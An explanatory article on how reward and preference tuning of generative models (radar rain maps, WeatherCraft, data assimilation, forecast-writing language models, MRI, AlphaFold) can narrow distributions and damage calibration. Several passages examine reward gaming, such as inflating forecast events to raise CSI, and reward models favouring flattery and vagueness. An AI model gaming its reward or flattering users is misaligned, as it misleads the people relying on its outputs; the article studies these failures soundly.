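For each past case, the intensity decoder draws ten maps. A program scores each map by its fractions skill score (FSS) in neighbourhoods 25 km across and by its frequency bias. For hourly totals, the FSS counts for 90% of the reward and the frequency bias for 10%. The thresholds are 0.25, 2, 8 and 16 mm.

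The training method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, is a simple policy gradient that compares each map's reward with the average reward of the other nine. A KL penalty and a small term for imitating the observed rain keep the decoder near its starting point. The stage took one day on 48 GPUs and used about a third of its 39,000 hourly records.

This short stage improved the forecasts more than any other component Sener and colleagues tested, including the US weather service's blended rain forecast as an input. The CSI and FSS improved substantially throughout the 24 hours, with the largest gains for heavier rain.

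They also checked whether the model had merely learned to satisfy the reward. It improved even at thresholds and neighbourhood sizes that the reward did not include, sometimes by more than at the rewarded ones. The reward for hourly totals gave the 16 mm threshold zero weight, so the gains for heavy rain are unlikely to come from exploiting particular cut-offs. The frequency bias remained low, and the power spectrum looked much the same with and without tuning. This is good evidence that rewards can improve where a model places rain without blurring it.

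### Would those checks detect a narrow ensemble?

An ensemble can pass all of FitzRoy's realism checks and still be overconfident. Suppose a small storm is equally likely to form anywhere along a 40 km line. With 25 km neighbourhoods, the FSS of a map with one such storm falls steadily from 1 when the storm is in the right place to 0 when it is 25 km away. Members that place the storm at random along the line, as they should, have an average FSS of 0.49, while members that always place it in the middle average 0.60.

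Both ensembles have the right number and size of storms and the right amount of detail, and their frequency bias and power spectra are identical. But the second ensemble shows no uncertainty about the storms' position, even though that position isn't known, and it gets a better FSS.

The frequency bias also doesn't test whether the total amount of rain varies enough. If rain covers 10% of the region on half of similar days and 30% on the other half, a model that always predicts 20% has a perfect frequency bias over the season.

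Sener and colleagues report good calibration, with no systematic over- or underconfidence at four rain thresholds, but their calibration curves describe the probability decoder, which the reward stage does not change. They also write that calibration did not suffer from the tuning, but the figure that compares maps with and without tuning covers only frequency bias, power spectra and one hurricane. They may mean frequency bias, which they use elsewhere in the paper to measure "intensity calibration". They report no spread for the tuned maps.

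Users who want the chance of rain in one town can take it from the probability decoder and ignore the maps. But a flood forecaster needs the chance of a large total over a river basin. The decoder treats each place separately, so it can't show how likely heavy rain is to fall in two valleys at the same time. That requires an ensemble of whole maps, and nobody has published a test of whether FitzRoy's maps would form a good one.

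The published forecasts are probably narrower than the tuned decoder itself. To produce a single forecast, Sener and colleagues lower the sampling temperature, by an amount they do not state. They also list a guidance weight of 3. If the weight works as in the previous section's formula, it would turn a 30% chance of a storm into 86% in the example where storms occur on 10% of all days. (The model applies guidance to tokens, so the effect on whole maps may differ.)

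Both settings make sense for a forecaster who wants one good map, but they make it harder to tell what the reward contributed, because lowering the temperature can have the same effect as rewarding accuracy. Running the untuned decoder at several temperatures would show how much of the gain is possible without tuning.

The case studies don't settle the question either. More than 300 mm of rain fell on the Texas Hill Country early one morning in July 2025. FitzRoy predicted extreme rain there 19 hours ahead but slightly overestimated the amount, while the main American high-resolution model forecast it poorly even six hours ahead. FitzRoy also forecast the extreme rain in Missouri in July 2026, about two years after its training data ends.

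These forecasts of particular events are impressive, but Sener and colleagues chose high-impact cases, and evaluating models only on disasters favours those that forecast disasters often. FitzRoy's frequency bias over the whole test period is reassuring because it shows only slight overprediction of heavy rain.

They also praise FitzRoy because its forecast changed little from one run to the next as the Texas flood approached. Forecasters like this consistency, and in this case the forecast was right. But a model with too little spread would be just as consistent when it was wrong, so consistency needs to be checked over many events.

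### More extremes, larger errors

WeatherCraft forecasts daily averages of 69 weather variables on a 1.5-degree grid. Li and colleagues tuned two copies of it for different purposes.

The land copy's reward is the CSI of hot and cold spells, which are runs of at least three days above the 90th percentile for the time of year or below the 10th. The program scores days 3 to 11 of each forecast and averages the results for heat and cold. The other copy's predicted winds, air temperature and pressure drive a separate ocean model, and the reward is the CSI of unusually warm sea surfaces on days 3 to 10.

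Li and colleagues compared two versions of GRPO. Plain GRPO draws eight independent forecasts for each starting date and gives every day of a forecast the same credit. Tree GRPO starts with two forecasts, splits each in two on day 4, and splits each branch in two again on day 7. It compares branches that share the same past. A good continuation from day 7 gets full credit for its own days, while the first three days, which it shares with three other forecasts, get about a quarter as much. Li and colleagues also mention FAKER-Air, a regional air-quality model that uses GRPO with separate rewards for different classes.

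The table gives averages over 128 starting dates from 2020 to 2022, with eight members each. The errors are root mean squared errors of single members, scaled so that variables can be compared.

| Task | Tuning | CSI | Error of the weather forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land extremes | None | 0.1767 | 0.6027 |
| | Plain GRPO | 0.1791 | 0.6064 |
| | Tree GRPO | 0.1822 | 0.6088 |
| Ocean extremes | None | 0.5561 | 0.5029 |
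| | Plain GRPO | 0.5576 | 0.5054 |
| | Tree GRPO | 0.5598 | 0.5088 |

Whenever the rewarded score rose, the error rose too. With tree GRPO, the CSI on land rose by 3.1% and the weather error by 1.0%. The error in air temperature, the variable that defines the hot and cold spells, rose from 3.34 to 3.39 °C. On the ocean task, the CSI rose by 0.7% and the weather error by 1.2%.

The error of single members rose, whereas it would be expected to fall if tuning had simply pulled them towards their average. The members' average squared error equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the ensemble variance, so the members may have become more different from one another, the ensemble mean may have become less accurate, or both.

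The increase on land could come from a larger spread or a less accurate ensemble mean. If the untuned eight-member ensemble was calibrated, the whole increase could be explained by a 2.3% larger spread with an equally accurate mean, or by a 1.8% larger error in the mean with the same spread. A larger spread would be an improvement if the original ensemble was too narrow, but a less accurate mean would make the forecasts worse.

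The fair CRPS would help to tell these explanations apart, since it would improve if the tuning had corrected a spread that was too small. If it got worse, developers would also need the spread and the error of the mean to tell whether the spread had become too large or the mean less accurate. Li and colleagues report the fair CRPS for the untuned model and for a separate version trained directly on that score, but not for the reward-tuned versions.

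### How much of the gain could be exaggeration?

The larger errors may result specifically from how the CSI is calculated. Forecasting an event raises the expected CSI wherever the event's chance exceeds CSI/(1 + CSI), which is only 15% at WeatherCraft's score on land. The reward therefore favors forecasting hot and cold spells in many places where they probably won't occur. Members with more extreme temperatures would have a higher CSI and larger errors, as in the table.

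A model could match the entire gain by forecasting about 6% more events, without learning anything new about where they will occur. If every grid cell has a 30% chance of an event and the model forecasts one in 30% of cells, independently of the outcome, the expected CSI is 0.176, about the same as WeatherCraft's before tuning. If the model forecasts events in 31.7% of cells instead, the expected CSI rises to 0.182.

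Real forecasts are not so uniform, and this doesn't show that WeatherCraft exaggerates. The frequency bias would test that directly, but the paper doesn't report it for hot and cold spells. FitzRoy's reward includes the frequency bias for rainfall amounts, which is a sensible protection against this kind of gaming, though it doesn't address the spread.

Li and colleagues illustrate the ocean results with a marine heatwave in the North Pacific in August 2020. In the region shown, tree GRPO raised the CSI from 0.571 to 0.626, as the tuned model correctly forecast areas of the heatwave that the original had missed. This gain is nearly 15 times the average over the 128 starting dates, so the case is not typical. It also fits both explanations, because a model would miss less of a heatwave if it had learned more about ocean heat or if it forecast warm water more often.

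The KL penalty probably did little to limit the change. Its weight was only 0.02, and training divided rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If training had reached the tilted distribution, the probability of a forecast one standard deviation better than another would have grown by a factor of about e⁵⁰ relative to the other's. The model changed only slightly because Li and colleagues made just 100 small updates.

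For both tasks, the best tree version on validation data was the one after the last update, so longer training might have raised the CSI further, and perhaps the errors too.

### Narrowing the distribution on purpose

A weather model starts its forecast from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. Observations cover only part of the atmosphere, so weather services combine them with an earlier forecast for the same moment, a process called data assimilation. Many states can fit the same observations, and a generative model can sample from them.

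Sun and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate plausible states from a forecast made 48 hours earlier with FengWu, an AI weather model. They then steered the samples towards simulated observations covering 1% of the atmosphere. They treated ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, as the truth.

To tune the model, Sun and colleagues drew 32 states for each past case and scored each state in three ways. The first two scores measure how close the state is to ERA5 and how well FengWu predicts the weather 48 hours ahead from that state. The third measures the balance between wind and pressure. Winners ranked in the top tenth on all three scores and losers in the bottom tenth. Sun and colleagues made 4,000 pairs of winners and losers from 2018 and trained the model on them with DPO for 500 steps.

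In the preprint's tests on 2019 data, the tuned model was more accurate with every method of using the observations. The percentages here come from the errors in the preprint's tables.

| Use of observations | Mean squared error of the state | Change | Mean squared error after 48 hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0643 → 0.0611 | −5.0% | 0.1146 → 0.1080 | −5.8% |
| Repainting (inserting observed values during generation) | 0.0623 → 0.0598 | −4.0% | 0.1123 → 0.1068 | −4.9% |
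| Guidance (steering samples towards the observations) | 0.0609 → 0.0593 | −2.6% | 0.0969 → 0.0943 | −2.7% |

The tuned model was also more accurate with real observations. In the tests of 48-hour forecasts, though, FengWu supplies both the reward and the evaluation, as Sun and colleagues explain in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Some of the gain could therefore be specific to FengWu, and a different weather model started from the same states might benefit less.

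The tuning here is meant to narrow the model's distribution, which most developers would regard as a side effect. Sun and colleagues argue that the original distribution may be too wide and that concentrating it gives better estimates. If it is too wide, the tuned model will be both more accurate and better calibrated.

However, lower errors can't establish this. If the original samples were calibrated, about half of a single sample's expected squared error would come from the variance of the distribution and half from the error of its mean. Cutting the variance by 10% would then lower the squared error by 5%, the same as the gain without observations, even if the model had learned nothing. States closer to the mean would also usually give 48-hour forecasts with lower squared error.

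The smaller gains with observations fit this explanation, because observations narrow the distribution before tuning has any effect. Sun and colleagues similarly say that stronger use of the observations leaves less room for improvement. But they would also expect smaller gains if tuning had supplied real information that the observations already contained. The preprint has no rank histogram or comparison of spread with error to show whether the original distribution was too wide or the tuned one is too narrow.

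In data assimilation, too narrow a distribution gives the old forecast too much weight. Suppose the forecast for a town is 10 °C and a thermometer reads 14 °C, each with an uncertainty of 2 °C. The best estimate is halfway between them, at 12 °C. If tuning wrongly halves the forecast's stated uncertainty, the estimate moves to 10.8 °C, giving little weight to a good observation. Weather services that use ensembles for data assimilation often widen them artificially to avoid this problem.

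The preprint's results show no sign of such harm. With guidance, the tuned model was still more accurate than the untuned one when Sun and colleagues increased the observed share of the atmosphere from 1% to 10%. Its accuracy gain for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, grew from 5.4% to 7.2%. If tuning had made the model's distribution far too narrow, the model should have had more trouble using the extra observations.

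### A reward for physical plausibility

Away from the equator and well above the ground, the wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel. Sun and colleagues measured how far the wind in each generated state departed from this balance at 500 hPa. Real winds are not perfectly balanced, so a state scored best if its average departure matched that of ERA5.

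Of the rewards in the four papers, this one is the closest to a reward for plausibility. It uses the true state only to obtain one number. A predicted state with its storms in the wrong places could therefore score very well, as long as its winds and pressures fitted together about as closely as they did in reality.

In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues tuned the model on this reward alone. The balance score rose from 93.85 to 95.00, compared with 94.19 when they used all three rewards. Overall accuracy got slightly worse, with mean squared error increasing by 0.3% without observations and 0.5% with guidance. Most of the 48-hour forecasts were also slightly worse.

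Tuning without observations did reduce the error in the height of the 500 hPa surface by 1.3%, probably because the balance depends directly on that height. Sun and colleagues suggest that their reward covers too few variables, and only one level, to improve all 69 variables. That may be true, but a broader measure of balance would still give a good score to any physically consistent state, including one from a different day.

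## Does the same problem appear in language models and other sciences?

A written forecast can also read well and be physically consistent but fail to match the day's weather. Meteorologists at the US National Weather Service (NWS) write forecast discussions, which explain how the weather will probably develop, which hazards matter most and how sure the forecasters are. In 2026, two teams tuned language models to write similar texts. These texts are harder to score than radar maps because many different versions can be good and no simple formula compares a paragraph with the weather.

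### Rewarding a forecast discussion

*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tuned models that look up weather data with code, draw maps and then write about 300 words on the continental United States. A second language model, GPT-OSS, compares each text with the NWS discussion for the same date and gives it two scores.

The first score comes from a rubric with six criteria, which include keeping the main hazards, giving their correct place and time, and giving correct physical reasons. To write the rubric, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase some NWS discussions faithfully and corrupt others by deleting weather claims or inserting claims from a different day. GPT-5.2 then revised the criteria until they separated the faithful versions from the corrupted ones.

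The second score checks individual claims in both directions. GPT-OSS lists the claims in the generated text and marks each one as supported, refuted or neutral, depending on what the NWS discussion contains. It then checks the NWS claims against the generated text. The score combines

precision = supported claims / (supported + refuted claims)

and recall, the share of NWS claims that the generated text supports. It is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

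Neutral claims don't count towards precision, so an invented detail doesn't lower it if the NWS discussion doesn't mention the subject. In one example from Yu and colleagues, GPT-OSS marked four claims as supported, one as refuted and four as neutral. That gives a precision of 80%, although the NWS discussion supports fewer than half of the claims. The refuted claim was a serious error, because it described the Southeast as stable and largely dry when the NWS expected severe storms there. The rubric is supposed to penalise invented details, so each score catches some of the errors that the other misses.

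Yu and colleagues tuned two models on 2,608 past dates. For each date, they sampled four texts and made those with above-average rewards more likely, without a KL penalty. Three language models, including GPT-OSS, then gave both scores on 197 later dates. The average of the six results rose from 0.506 to 0.571 for the larger tuned model, compared with 0.556 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

Some of that lead probably comes from fitting the judge used in training. On the rubric, the tuned model beat GPT-5.6-Luna by 0.090 with GPT-OSS as the judge, but by only 0.065 and 0.030 with the other two judges. Both also gave GPT-5.6-Luna the better claim score.

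To test GPT-OSS's automatic labels, Yu and colleagues asked three meteorologists to label the same 100 claims. GPT-OSS chose the same label as the individual experts for 37%, 57% and 63% of the claims, while pairs of experts agreed on 46%, 48% and 57%. GPT-OSS therefore agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard because two experts agreed on only about half the claims. Contradictions, where one chose "supported" and the other "refuted", were rarer between GPT-OSS and an expert (4% to 8%) than between two experts (10% to 14%).

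The meteorologists never ranked whole discussions, so it isn't known whether they would prefer the tuned model's writing. Yu and colleagues call this an important next step.

### Copying a forecaster's doubts

One rubric criterion is whether the text matches the confidence of the NWS discussion, for example by using "possible" where the forecaster did. This measures how well the model copies forecasters' language. Measuring calibration would require counting how often events described as "possible" or "likely" happened.

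The difference matters here because, when the model requests a forecast, the software returns a reconstruction of the weather that actually followed. Yu and colleagues chose this so that errors in a weather model would not affect their test of the writing. But the model then has much more information than the forecaster who wrote the NWS discussion. Suppose the forecaster wrote that heavy rain was possible in Georgia, and the data show that it fell. A model that reported its uncertainty accurately would describe the rain as almost certain, but the rubric rewards it for writing "possible". Tuning could teach the model to sound as unsure as a forecaster regardless of its own evidence.

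### Experts' choices in WeatherSyn

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherSyn*, collected expert judgements of whole texts. Their model takes 12 maps of current conditions around an American city and writes a forecast for the next four days. They trained it first to imitate forecasts written by experts, then on varied wordings of the same facts, and finally tuned it with DPO.

Zheng and colleagues chose the winners and losers for DPO by automated comparison with expert texts, not by human judgement. They drew 40 texts for each case from 2021, and a language model reduced each day's forecast to categories such as "cool", "strong wind" and "precipitation". They built the winning text from daily forecasts whose categories matched the expert's text perfectly and the losing text from the worst matches, which produced 1,241 pairs.

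They then tested the model on forecasts from 2022. The last two columns show how often experts ranked each version first among all the systems compared.

| Training stage | Claim score (F1) | First for factual consistency | First for summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.55 | 11% | 12% |
| Varied wordings added | 0.59 | 17% | 15% |
| DPO added | 0.59 | 29% | 30% |

After DPO, experts were much more likely to rank the model first for factual accuracy, but its overall claim score did not change. Its score for weather fronts fell from 0.43 to 0.36, and its score for wind rose slightly.

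Tuning seems to have made these forecasts more convincing but no more accurate. However, the categories record only that a day will be cool, not how cool or what time the front will arrive, so the experts may have noticed real improvements that the score missed. The experts were also correcting rankings made by four language models, which had put the DPO version first for factual consistency 33% of the time, and those rankings could have influenced them.

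The categories also remove any uncertainty in the text. In one of the paper's examples, an approaching front "may bring a few showers late in the day", and the extracted category is precipitation. A forecast of certain rain would get the same category, so DPO didn't reward the right degree of doubt. None of Zheng and colleagues' five kinds of evaluation measures stated uncertainty. All of them compare the text with an expert's forecast or ask for a ranking, so they don't directly test whether the predicted weather occurred.

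### Calibration before and after tuning

Researchers can test calibration more easily when a question has one correct answer. They can measure a language model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, or by asking it to state a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that one of these measures can be well calibrated when the other is not.

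Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model can get an error of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, much as a forecaster can by repeating the climate average. Researchers therefore also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random.

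We have good reason to expect language models to be calibrated before preference tuning, because developers first train them to predict text using the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. Its theory predicts that a model will be calibrated when it can predict from the question alone which answers it is likely to give. The theory doesn't rule out calibration after training on rewards or preferences, but it gives no reason to expect it.

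The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The model's calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before reinforcement learning from human feedback to 0.074 afterwards. Developers rarely publish this comparison now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public documentation of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

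Open models let outsiders check each stage of training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to a Llama model and three successive tuned versions of it. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the answers given with at least 95% confidence. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of those answers wrong.

| Version | Answers with at least 95% confidence | Share of those that were wrong |
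|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 6.8% | 4% |
| After imitating example answers | 14.4% | 8% |
| After DPO | 24.1% | 12% |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 28.5% | 13% |

The model became confident about more questions, and a larger share of its confident answers was wrong. Other tables in the paper conflict on whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy, so these results are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. The first increase came from imitation, before any preferences or rewards were used, so preferences and rewards can't be the only cause.

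*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an explanation called "preference collapse", in which a model tuned on preferences ignores alternative answers that could be correct. The tilted distribution narrows a forecast ensemble in the same way.

### When tuning did not make calibration worse

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same material. They conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence, but the effect is less clear in their averages over seven benchmarks.

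| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Reinforcement learning and DPO both lowered the calibration error, though by much less than imitation did. Only DPO made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration errors to higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident on every group of questions and its confidence stays the same, each percentage point gained in accuracy lowers the calibration error by 0.01. By that rule, higher accuracy would explain most of the drop for reinforcement learning and about two thirds of it for DPO.

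The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what such training does to a calibrated model. The result fits the earlier bell-curve calculations, in which tuning could improve a poor forecast and still leave it overconfident.

The starting model's confidence was also of little practical use as a scale. Xie and colleagues had the model look up a reference text whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that led to a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most of the model's confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After imitation training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

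Models can also be badly calibrated before this kind of tuning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 for every starting model tested on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers during training then made the models even more overconfident.

### Measurements on models from 2026

Recent commercial models range from nearly calibrated to very overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 at its standard setting had a calibration error of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, had 0.344. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was less well calibrated than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with an error of 0.086. A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models.

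Calibration depends on both the task and the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that, in question answering, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions, but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

Yet GPT-5.6-sol was almost perfectly calibrated when judging whether a portrait was a photograph or AI-generated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most models tested a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points, so calibration on this task was improving quickly. Overconfidence on some portraits and underconfidence on others can cancel out in an average, but GPT-5.6-sol also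 had one of the best Brier scores.

These tests can't show how much preference tuning contributed to the errors, because they compare finished models and don't include the same models before tuning.

### What reward models prefer

A language model can pick up the biases of the reward model used to tune it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features that can make an answer look better without improving its content: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

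For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature. A second rewrite removed it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three large language models used as judges.

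The automatic judges preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. (The paper calls this "miscalibration", but it measures disagreement between judges, not whether probabilities match outcomes.)

The reward models disagreed with people about formatting only about 15% of the time, because people often liked lists too. They disagreed about jargon and vagueness more than 50% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. The language models used as judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time.

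Part of the cause seems to be in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can learn these patterns as shortcuts. In the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

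A preference for vagueness would be especially harmful in forecasting, though the questions were not about weather. "Unsettled, with some showers around" is hardly ever wrong but gives no usable probability, whereas "a 30% chance of more than 10 mm" can be checked over many days. If a reward model scores the vague forecast higher, tuning could stop the language model from stating probabilities at all, without making it sound overconfident.

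### Invented features in medical scans

In medical imaging, a plausible but invented detail can look like a disease or hide one. An MRI scanner records an image as a set of waves of different lengths and directions, and recording all of them takes time. To shorten the scan, hospitals can record only some of the waves and have a neural network reconstruct the image.

Many images fit an incomplete recording equally well. As a simplified example, suppose the measurements show only that two neighbouring pixels add up to 10. The true values could be 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. A network trained to minimise squared error will produce 5 and 5, while one trained for realism will produce one of the two sharp versions. All three images match the measurements, so comparing an image with the scanner's data can't reveal a wrong guess.

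The 2020 fastMRI challenge showed that such errors occur in practice. Eight groups submitted 19 entries that reconstructed brain scans from about a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements. Radiologists judged the leading entries by how well they showed disease. The team they ranked highest also scored best on structural similarity, a computed measure of how closely an image matches the full scan.

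Despite this agreement about the winner, the organisers found invented anatomy in some of the entries. One image contained a false blood vessel, another had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft in the brain, and a third had a false fold or vessel. A small false vessel changes few pixels, so it barely affects the similarity score. Ranking first doesn't show that an entry's images are free of invented features. Radiologists who don't have the full scan for comparison also can't recognise a false vessel that looks exactly like a real one.

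Training for realism can cause these inventions directly. In 2018, Cohen, Luck and Honari trained networks to convert one kind of brain MRI into another, and penalised them when their outputs as a group did not resemble a collection of real images. The networks tended to remove tumours from patients' scans when the real collection contained none, and to add them when it contained many. The outputs could therefore be realistic in Blau and Michaeli's sense but wrong about individual patients.

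If doctors use a generative model to draw several reconstructions from the same measurements, they can see which details are uncertain, such as a vessel that appears in only half of the images. But if developers tuned the model on radiologists' preferences between individual images, the reconstructions might all show the vessel, even though the measurements contained no more evidence for it than before.

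### Plausible structures in biology

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them. It uses a diffusion model, as many of the radar forecasts do. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, usually showed parts of a protein that have no fixed shape as long, loose ribbons, which biologists learned to recognise as a sign of uncertainty. AlphaFold 3's diffusion model sometimes produced false structures for these parts that looked compact and realistic.

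AlphaFold 3 usually gave these regions a low confidence score, so the uncertainty was still reported, but it was no longer visible in the picture itself. Its developers added AlphaFold 2's predictions to the training data so that the new model would draw ribbons again. The ribbons are a poor picture of any single shape the protein takes, but like a blurred rain map, they show where the prediction is uncertain.

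AlphaFold 3 can also predict too little variety in protein shapes without preference tuning. Cereblon, a protein that helps mark other proteins for destruction, is open when nothing is attached to it and closes around certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with and without a drug attached. Its developers warned that running the model with different random numbers does not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution.

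Testing a tuned structure model for calibration would therefore require checking how often it generates each shape, as well as comparing its best prediction with a laboratory structure. If experiments show that a protein is open 30% of the time, about 30% of the generated structures should be open.

Physical checks help with a different fault. In 2023, Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane found that neural networks that predict how a drug fits into a protein often placed atoms impossibly close together or distorted the drug's bonds. A reward that removed only these errors would in principle be as harmless as the one that removed speckled rain maps. But a physical check would not catch a prediction that fits the drug neatly into the wrong part of the protein.

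### Designing and predicting

Whether narrowing is harmful depends on what people do with the outputs. A chemist designing a drug wants molecules that work and doesn't need their variety to match anything in nature, so concentrating on high-reward candidates helps. The chemist can also test the candidates before anyone takes the drug. A flood forecaster, however, has to act before the outcome is known, and needs to know how likely the harmful outcomes are.

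Even in design, too much narrowing can be a disadvantage. Suppose each molecule from an untuned generator has a 10% chance of working, and tuning raises this to 30%. The chemist has enough money to test ten.

| Generator | Chance that one molecule works | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, candidates succeed independently | 10% | 65% |
| Tuned, candidates succeed independently | 30% | 97% |
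| Tuned, candidates are near-copies that succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% |

The tuned generator is much better than the untuned one if its candidates remain different, but worse if they are nearly identical. Designers therefore need only enough variety to avoid repeating the same mistake, which is a much weaker requirement than getting the proportion of each kind of candidate right.

Many uses of language models involve both finding a correct answer and making predictions. A mathematician who asks for a proof wants one correct proof and can check it, so the variety of the model's other attempts hardly matters. Deciding which problems to work on requires predicting which ones the model can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance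 of settling, and stated its chance for each. It then tried to settle 87 of them. The AUROC was 0.714, so a conjecture it settled had a higher stated chance than one it didn't about 71% of the time. That is useful for deciding which problems to try first. Someone who has to plan around the number of successes also needs the percentages to be accurate, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

Users of medical scans and weather maps often want a single good image, as they would in a design task, but the patient's anatomy and tomorrow's rain don't depend on which image people prefer. A developer can reasonably tune a model to choose one clear map for a television broadcast, as long as the probabilities come from an ensemble that either hasn't had the same tuning or has passed a separate calibration test.

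## How can a model be tuned without losing calibration?

A developer who wants good maps and good probabilities from the same model has to change what the reward measures. Any reward for single outputs can move a calibrated model's probabilities away from the true ones, even if each output is scored accurately. The main remedy is to score the ensemble members together with a proper scoring rule.

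### Rewarding the ensemble

The fair CRPS is a natural choice, because it favours the true distribution for an ensemble of any size. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the score with its sign reversed. For members x₁ to x_m and an observation y,

reward = 1/(2m(m − 1)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| − (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y|.

Policy-gradient methods compare the members of a group, so they need a separate reward for each one. Collecting the terms that contain member i, and multiplying by m, gives

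reward for member i = average distance from xᵢ to the other members − |xᵢ − y|.

A member's reward falls with its distance from the observation and rises with its distance from the other members. Suppose a storm of intensity 10 has a 30% chance of hitting a town, and each member predicts either the storm or a dry day. The table gives the average reward over the possible outcomes.

| Share of members with the storm | Reward for a storm member | Reward for a dry member |
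|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2 | −2 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −2 | +2 |

Storm members get a higher reward than dry members when the ensemble shows too few storms, and a lower one when it shows too many. Training therefore moves the share of storm members toward 30%, where the two rewards are equal and training no longer shifts it. If the reward left out the distance between members, storm members would average −7 and dry members −3 regardless of that share, and training would remove the storms.

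A KL penalty does no harm here if the original model is calibrated, because leaving the model unchanged then gives both the best expected score and the lowest penalty.

However, a standard step in GRPO would spoil this reward. In the calibrated ensemble, storm members outscore dry ones by 14 when the storm comes, and dry members outscore storm ones by 6 when it doesn't. These gaps balance because 30% of 14 equals 70% of 6. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which makes the two gaps equal. Dry members then score higher 70% of the time and lower 30% of the time, by the same margin, so training removes the storms. Sener and colleagues normalise over a whole batch of cases instead, which would largely preserve the difference between the gaps.

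The weight on the distance between ensemble members also has to be set correctly. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (the 2025 Lorenz '96 study) tested this on a small set of equations that imitates weather around a circle of latitude. Lowering the weight made the ensembles narrower, as the theory predicts.

### WeatherCraft's second branch

Li and colleagues improved WeatherCraft's fair CRPS without a policy-gradient reward. Starting again from the untuned model, they generated two forecasts for each past date and minimised

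½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|),

averaged over all variables and grid points. They calculated directly how a small change to the network would change this score. That is awkward for a model that chooses tokens, because a choice between tokens jumps from one value to another. They used the chosen tokens to make the forecast and a smooth approximation to work out the change, which biases the calculation.

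Tuning consisted of 500 updates on one-day forecasts and then 625 on two-day forecasts. The table shows the results for eight-member ensembles on 1,081 starting dates from 2020 to 2022.

| Lead time | Fair CRPS | Change | Error of the ensemble mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.0602 → 0.0584 | −3.0% | 0.1453 → 0.1446 | −0.5% |
| 5 days | 0.1526 → 0.1441 | −5.6% | 0.3721 → 0.3618 | −2.8% |
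| 10 days | 0.2252 → 0.2181 | −3.2% | 0.5474 → 0.5385 | −1.6% |
| 15 days | 0.2476 → 0.2421 | −2.2% | 0.5967 → 0.5906 | −1.0% |

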